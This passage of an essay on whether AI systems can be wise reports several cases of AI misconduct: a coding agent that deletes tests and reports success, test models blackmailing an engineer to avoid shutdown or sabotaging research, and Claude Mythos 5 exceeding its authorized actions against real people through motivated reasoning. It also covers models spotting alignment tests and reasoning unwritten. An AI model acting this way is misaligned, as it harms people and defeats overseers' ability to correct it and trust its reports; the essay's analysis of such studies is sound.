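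Training may not be enough in any case. No amount of listening to speech will get a squirrel to talk, and the authors think today's models might similarly lack the necessary architecture. They list some speculative additions:

- a checkpoint that pauses the system when its confidence falls below a threshold
- a separate module that criticizes draft answers
- debates between independently trained systems

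The checkpoint seems best suited to questions with right answers. A chatbot could be confident about every fact of the father's case and still be unable to weigh his safety against his independence.

To measure wisdom in AI, they would start from tasks like Baltes's, in which raters score people's reflections on a dilemma. Testers would need to write new, detailed dilemmas, because the published ones are in the AI's training data. Other models could score the responses if their scores agreed with human raters'. Some dilemmas would be ones an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

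Scoring the reasoning has a clear advantage over scoring outcomes, since a foolish plan can turn out well by luck. But raters still see only what the model writes. The paper accepts that no test can replace experience in the real world, and therefore recommends integrating AI into society slowly.

### Concern for others

The article also concedes that wisdom involves more than metacognition, because most psychological theories of wisdom include concern for others and the common good. But it suggests that good strategy may lead to much the same behaviour, because even a selfish person may do best by serving the common good when people deal with each other repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. It adds that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative, and that perhaps wise AI would be too.

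This is the weakest part of the proposal. A swindler also needs to understand other people's viewpoints, and someone who is considerate only to protect a reputation is not wise by Aristotle's standard. The evidence about people may not apply to machines, because people usually learn to consider others' views while growing up among people they care about, and a model might acquire the skill without the care. The proposal also leaves open whether someone could use wise AI maliciously. These problems don't undermine its account of wise reasoning, but it does not yet explain what would make an agent wise.

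They also try to reassure readers by predicting that, at least in the medium term, AI "will remain a collaborative tool" and will not act autonomously. But by late 2026 AI agents were working alone or in large teams, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When a chatbot only gives advice, the woman can supply the concern for her father that it may lack. If an agent arranges the care home for her, she may not be there when it has to choose.

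### Reception and a rival design

Published responses to the article have been mostly friendly, though those described here don't test its design. Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety, summarized the article for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in that field. In *Linkpost to a Summary of "Imagining and building wise machines"*, he called its emphasis on metacognition insightful. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), about a general model of how minds work, cites the article. According to Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, the researchers plan to work with industry next on computational models of human wisdom.

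Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, would place wisdom in a layer above the AI agent that governs its goals. He describes a coding agent that is told to clean up a repository, deletes the tests and reports success. The agent may have chosen a good strategy for its goal, but it did not check whether it should pursue the goal as stated. Before any action, Chang's added layer must make explicit how far ahead to count the consequences, whom they affect and which losses are irreversible. It would refer hard cases to people.

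Chang does not claim that this would make a machine wise in the human sense, but he argues that wisdom is separate from intelligence, since a highly intelligent system could pursue a terrible goal. That is a good reason not to expect intelligence alone to produce good goals, but it does not show that good goals require a separate layer. Although Chang leaves the formal details and the tests to later work, his question about irreversible losses addresses autonomous agents more directly than most of what Johnson and his co-authors propose.

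### Jeste and Sternberg on machines

Other psychologists and psychiatrists who study wisdom are more doubtful about wise machines. Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond artificial intelligence*, define wisdom as a uniquely human trait that includes compassion, emotional control, self-reflection and the ability to act despite uncertainty. They argue that only humans can truly be wise, because only humans have consciousness, autonomy and will. Yet they want engineers to build artificial wisdom, meaning systems that learn from their mistakes, behave compassionately and help users make wise decisions. Such a system would have no emotions to control, but it could be a "wisdom coach" and help someone see a distressing event differently.

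Jeste, a geriatric psychiatrist, and his co-authors expect machines to give wise advice but not to be wise agents. They rule out wise agents largely by definition, so no machine's performance could change their conclusion. They propose a test adapted from Alan Turing's, in which an evaluator discusses questions such as moral dilemmas by text with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell them apart. This measures resemblance to a person more than wisdom, because a machine could pass by giving advice as foolish as the person's, or fail because its advice was noticeably better.

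Robert Sternberg, who proposed the balance theory, has written more about how AI affects human wisdom than about whether a machine could be wise. Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, call analytical, creative and ethical reasoning "uniquely human", but offer little defence of the claim. Their main concern is that people lose abilities they stop using. They cite a field study of about a thousand high-school students, in which those who practised mathematics with a chatbot did 48% better while they had it. After the researchers took it away, these students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed for tutoring largely prevented the loss. The study did not address whether wisdom fades in the same way as mathematical skill.

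In a 2026 symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari, Sternberg wrote that the measure of wisdom is action, not "the cleverness of contrived solutions to hypothetical problems". He had in mind leaders who said wise things on tests and became autocrats in power, but his objection also applies to the scored reflections that Johnson's group wants to collect from AI. AI agents also act, and researchers can observe what they do, so the objection doesn't rule out a wise machine. For Sternberg, though, wisdom also means doing the right thing because it is right, and actions alone may not reveal that. Glück was more hopeful in the symposium and thought AI might help people find wise solutions to complex problems, though others could use it for deeply unwise ends.

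In *Does AI increase cognitive abilities, decrease them* (2026), Sternberg advises using generative AI to support higher thinking rather than replace it. Johnson's group shares the worry that AI could replace such thinking, and lists the possible decline of human wisdom among its open questions.

### Automating wisdom and philosophy

Some people in AI safety want to build machines that improve the thinking behind humanity's biggest decisions. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, held an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. The organizers argued that AI will take over more and more kinds of thinking, and that the order in which it does so matters. If AI speeds up technology long before it improves judgment, people will have to make dangerous decisions without the good advice that later AI might have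 given them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had been raising a related problem for years. Philosophers seem to make progress on some questions, but nobody can explain well how they do it, so developers do not know what to train a model to do. If they reward arguments that people find convincing, they may get a model that is good at convincing people. A computer can check each line of a mathematical proof, but no comparable check exists for an argument about what we owe to future generations.

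Leong hopes for what he calls a "wisdom explosion", by analogy with an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. In a wisdom explosion, wise AI advisers would help people make better decisions, including decisions about how to build wiser advisers. He saw a similar idea in the "virtuous cycle" that Johnson and his co-authors describe, in which AI's robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety each make the others easier to achieve.

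One weakness in the analogy is that engineers can test whether a new system is better at programming than the last one, but an adviser with a subtly mistaken view of what matters may recommend a successor that shares the mistake, and the people who rely on its advice may struggle to notice. Johnson's group asks how humans would know if AI became wiser than they are. Dai's problem would have to be solved first, since the cycle depends on somebody being able to recognize better philosophy.

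### Asking people which values are wiser

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, proposes building a map of people's values and training AI on it. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman described the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A participant first considers a difficult message to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A second chatbot then interviews the participant about how the first should respond. It goes beyond slogans and opinions to find what the participant would pay attention to when making such a choice, and records this as a value.

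Participants next see pairs of values, each with a short story about someone who moved from one value to the other, and say whether that person became wiser. In the father's case, one value might be to watch for physical dangers, and the other might be to notice which parts of the day still let him feel in charge of his life and make those parts safe. If many participants say that someone who moves from the first to the second has become wiser, the map gets an arrow in that direction for situations of that kind. The institute calls the result a moral graph.

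The researchers tested this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

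That last result is the most interesting because it suggests that people can recognize wisdom they do not have. The satisfaction figures show that participants accepted the process, which matters for legitimacy, but a group can be satisfied with a mistaken conclusion. A language model also wrote the stories, and how it wrote them may have influenced the votes. The trial tested how to collect values but did not train a model on them. A model trained on them might give advice that many people would call wise, though the wisdom would come from the people who supplied the values.

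### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Some researchers at AI companies also think that rules are not enough. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that safe systems can be "narrowly rule-following without being wise or judicious". They want AI to actively support human flourishing, but warn that it could become paternalistic unless people decide for themselves what flourishing means.

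Anthropic is trying to give its AI model Claude practical wisdom. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants and which it uses in training. It hopes Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent, a far more ambitious aim than giving good advice. Anthropic uses "good values" to mean real care about doing right and the practical wisdom to apply it in actual situations, rather than a fixed list of values. It cares less about Claude's ability to theorize about ethics than about its ability to act well in a particular case.

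The constitution acknowledges that rules are predictable and transparent, make violations easy to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But people who write rules cannot foresee every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can change its broader idea of itself. In its example, a model is trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Experiments can test this claim about training.

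Anthropic therefore explains its reasons throughout the document, hoping that Claude will agree with them and extend them to new cases. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, for cases where predictable refusal matters more than nuanced judgment. Johnson's group would align AI with strategies to avoid choosing values. Anthropic does choose some, including honesty and the concern for others that the group's plan lacks. This choice also means that a private company is deciding much of what goodness will mean for a system that many people consult.

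For now, the constitution asks Claude to place not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical judgment. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or resist correction. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give Claude mistaken values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. That seems sensible, and a wise person who knew that their upbringing might have gone wrong in ways they could not detect might accept the same terms. Anthropic also does not treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes Claude's opinion.

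## What tests and deployed systems show

In 2025 the psychologists Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. On average they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

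Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. For their own comparison in 2023, they chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide and did not tell the raters who had written each reply. The raters were 100 people from an online panel, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly academics but with some clergy.

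Some raters scored single replies for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's replies scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other raters saw both replies and picked GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for the online panel, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students.

The experts' choices matter most because experts are the most competent judges. But only 11 experts chose, so their true rate of preferring GPT-4 could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, which is compatible with a clear preference either way. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably do at least as well.

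### Whether people want moral advice from AI

In their main experiment, Meincke and his co-authors divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather ask a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read both replies, knowing which was the AI's, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third group read the same replies without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases.

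The researchers asked the first group whom they would consult and the second which reply was more useful, so the jump between them doesn't necessarily show that people change their minds once they see good advice. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner because the words were identical, and naming who wrote them lowered support for the AI by about seven percentage points. *A moral Turing test* reports a similar bias. Participants agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

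These answers concern trust and usefulness, and someone can find advice useful without thinking the adviser wise. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024), Maksim Rudnev, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked about 2,700 people to compare figures such as scientists, teachers and politicians. Participants judged wisdom by two qualities, reflective thinking and awareness of other people's feelings and needs. The survey did not include AI. If people apply the same standard to machines, many may hesitate to call a chatbot wise, even when they prefer its advice, because they doubt that it is aware of anyone's feelings.

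### What ratings measure

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that ratings from an online crowd show much about the quality of moral advice. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he said that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah, the columnist, had thought about for a long time. That is a problem for a study of dilemmas, because a wise answer is most likely to be unwelcome at first when the case is hard.

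Style can also affect these ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference largely to the way GPT-4 wrote. Meincke and his colleagues reduced the effect of style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they acknowledge that their raters still judged the advice and its delivery together. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade you that its ethical advice is good.

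So the ratings measure perceived wisdom. This has some value, because advice has to persuade someone before it can help. But nobody in these experiments followed the advice, so its results are unknown. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman to try a month with a daily carer. A rater can see that the suggestion is humane and sensible, but can't know that her father will refuse to open the door.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read both replies favoured the AI less often than people who had read neither. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional. One, for example, was about whether it is acceptable to move beach gear that strangers have left unattended. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had given abstract advice. This is only an impression from four cases, but the weakness is plausible, because an adviser can consider every side and still be of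 little use if it won't recommend anything.

Rating a single reply also doesn't measure how advice affects a person over time. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* explains that some scholars want AI moral advisers to question users and help them reason for themselves. Testing whether this works would require following the same people for months to see whether they became better at handling dilemmas without the chatbot.

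### Humility, consistency and self-knowledge

The obvious test of wise reasoning is to give a model dilemmas like Baltes's and have trained raters score its responses, as Johnson's group proposes. The evidence here comes from narrower tests that each measure one part of wise reasoning.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) comes closest to a psychologist's test. It compares 21 language-model respondents with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. Each respondent assessed how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided whether they should receive a disability benefit. Each also completed a questionnaire on intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one's beliefs may be wrong. The models averaged 41.43 and the human experts 29.03.

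But in both groups, respondents who scored higher on humility did not make decisions about the benefit that were more consistent with their own assessments of how well people functioned. The questionnaire only records what respondents say about themselves, and a model can learn from text which answers sound humble. The result raises the same doubt about the human experts' scores, and about psychologists' use of questionnaires to measure wisdom.

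Wise reasoning should also respond to what matters in a situation and ignore what does not. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions could shift when they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments do not hold up. The models they tested are old by now, so the result is stronger evidence of the danger of trusting a single wording than it is about today's systems. People's moral judgments shift with wording too, though one hopes a wise person's shift less.

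Several researchers have tested metacognition directly. One measure comes from the psychology of perception and compares two quantities:

- *d′* measures how well a respondent tells right answers from wrong ones.
- *meta-d′* measures how well the respondent's confidence separates its own correct answers from its mistakes.

Dividing *meta-d′* by *d′* gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means roughly that the respondent's confidence is as informative as its performance allows, and 0 means that its confidence is no guide to whether it is right. Without the division, a model that knows a lot could also seem good at judging whether its own answers are right.

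The findings on this and other measures conflict. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites some experiments in which models seem to reflect on their own thinking, and others in which their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The conflict is partly about definitions, since some researchers call any revision of a draft "metacognition". *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) concludes from earlier work that models' self-correction is fragile and often depends on prompts or outside checks. Grossmann and Karimi also helped write the proposal for wise machines, so they have no obvious reason to play down what models can do.

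One narrow part of metacognition is knowing when one does not know a fact. Liu and colleagues cite research in which language models gave false answers with high certainty, a pattern that held across models and tasks.

Fixing this fault would give a model only a small part of wisdom. A model could avoid false answers by refusing every question, but that would not make it wise. The woman's question, unlike a factual one, also has no right answer. A chatbot could list exactly which facts about her father it lacks and still give his wishes too little weight.

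Testers may also find reasoning harder to observe. In December 2026, Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If models write down less of their reasoning, raters who score the written part will learn less about whether the process was wise.

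### Skill at tasks with a measurable result

Experienced researchers often can't say why one scientific experiment looks more promising than another. If an AI system chose experiments better than they do, that would count against Dreyfus's view that a feel for a problem needs a humanlike body.

But it would be at most a part of wisdom. If each research problem had a measurable result, a bad choice would show up in the score, and everyone could agree on what counted as doing well. The family has no such score. They can't move the father into a care home ten times and keep the best outcome, and the brother and sister disagree about which outcome would be best. And if people supplied the goals, the system's skill would be closer to what Aristotle called cleverness.

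### Training on advice and conduct in other settings

Whether an AI system could be a wise agent depends partly on what it does when it has a task of its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested older Claude models, mainly on fictional dilemmas in which the model pursues a goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

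Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

Another experiment trained a model on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. This model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, where the models trained on the dilemmas had improved little.

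Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as before any training. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

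So giving advice and acting well are not completely separate skills in these models. Anthropic had argued that explained reasons would carry over to new cases better than examples alone, and in these experiments they did. But the experiments cannot show whether the model cared about the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they didn't test, and that they worked mostly with smaller models.

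Lindsey was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov's group also saw training that failed to carry over, but Lindsey was writing seven months later, after several incidents with newer models. His judgment deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer.

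### Saying one thing and doing another

One of those incidents happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions aimed at real people who were not part of it. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the testers had authorized. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the most serious case caused no real-world harm.

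In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the harmful act and edited its summary of its own work, adding facts indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs, and in others asked it about the target and what its task allowed.

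After about four such facts, the model usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and fell outside its task. Yet when it continued the task, it went ahead in every run, even after 16 facts. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to go ahead, the model still did so in three of 25 runs.

Anyone who had only questioned the model would have concluded that it judged the case correctly. This is a serious problem for tests that score what a model says about a dilemma, because by Aristotle's standard, anyone who fails to act on a correct judgment lacks practical wisdom.

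However, the model may not have judged the case correctly while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real, all supporting the convenient conclusion that it was only part of the simulation. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model in the comparison, including weaker ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. Smith would not call this judgment, because Mythos 5 kept adjusting its picture of the world to suit the task.

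People do this too. In a 1973 study, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to give a short talk in another building, some of them on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students in no hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those running late. The study doesn't show that people cannot be wise, but it does suggest that wisdom has to hold up under the pressure of a task, and Mythos 5's did not.

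The gap was not peculiar to one model. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often went ahead after stating, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, although for some of them the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, the researchers counted how often each of eight models attempted a comparable act:

| Model | Share of runs |
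|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The zeros are also hard to interpret. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the act was harmful or outside its task. On Sternberg's view, which requires doing the right thing because it is right, only Opus 5.5's restraint would count as evidence of wisdom. Even that depends on its written reasoning, which may not match what drove its choices.

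Anthropic's newer models clearly behaved better than Mythos 5. They also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from spotting the test. To find out, researchers would need scenarios that the models can't recognize as tests, or a way to see from a model's internals why it held back. The scenarios were all cybersecurity challenges, so they do not show how the same models would behave in other work, such as arranging a care home for someone's father.
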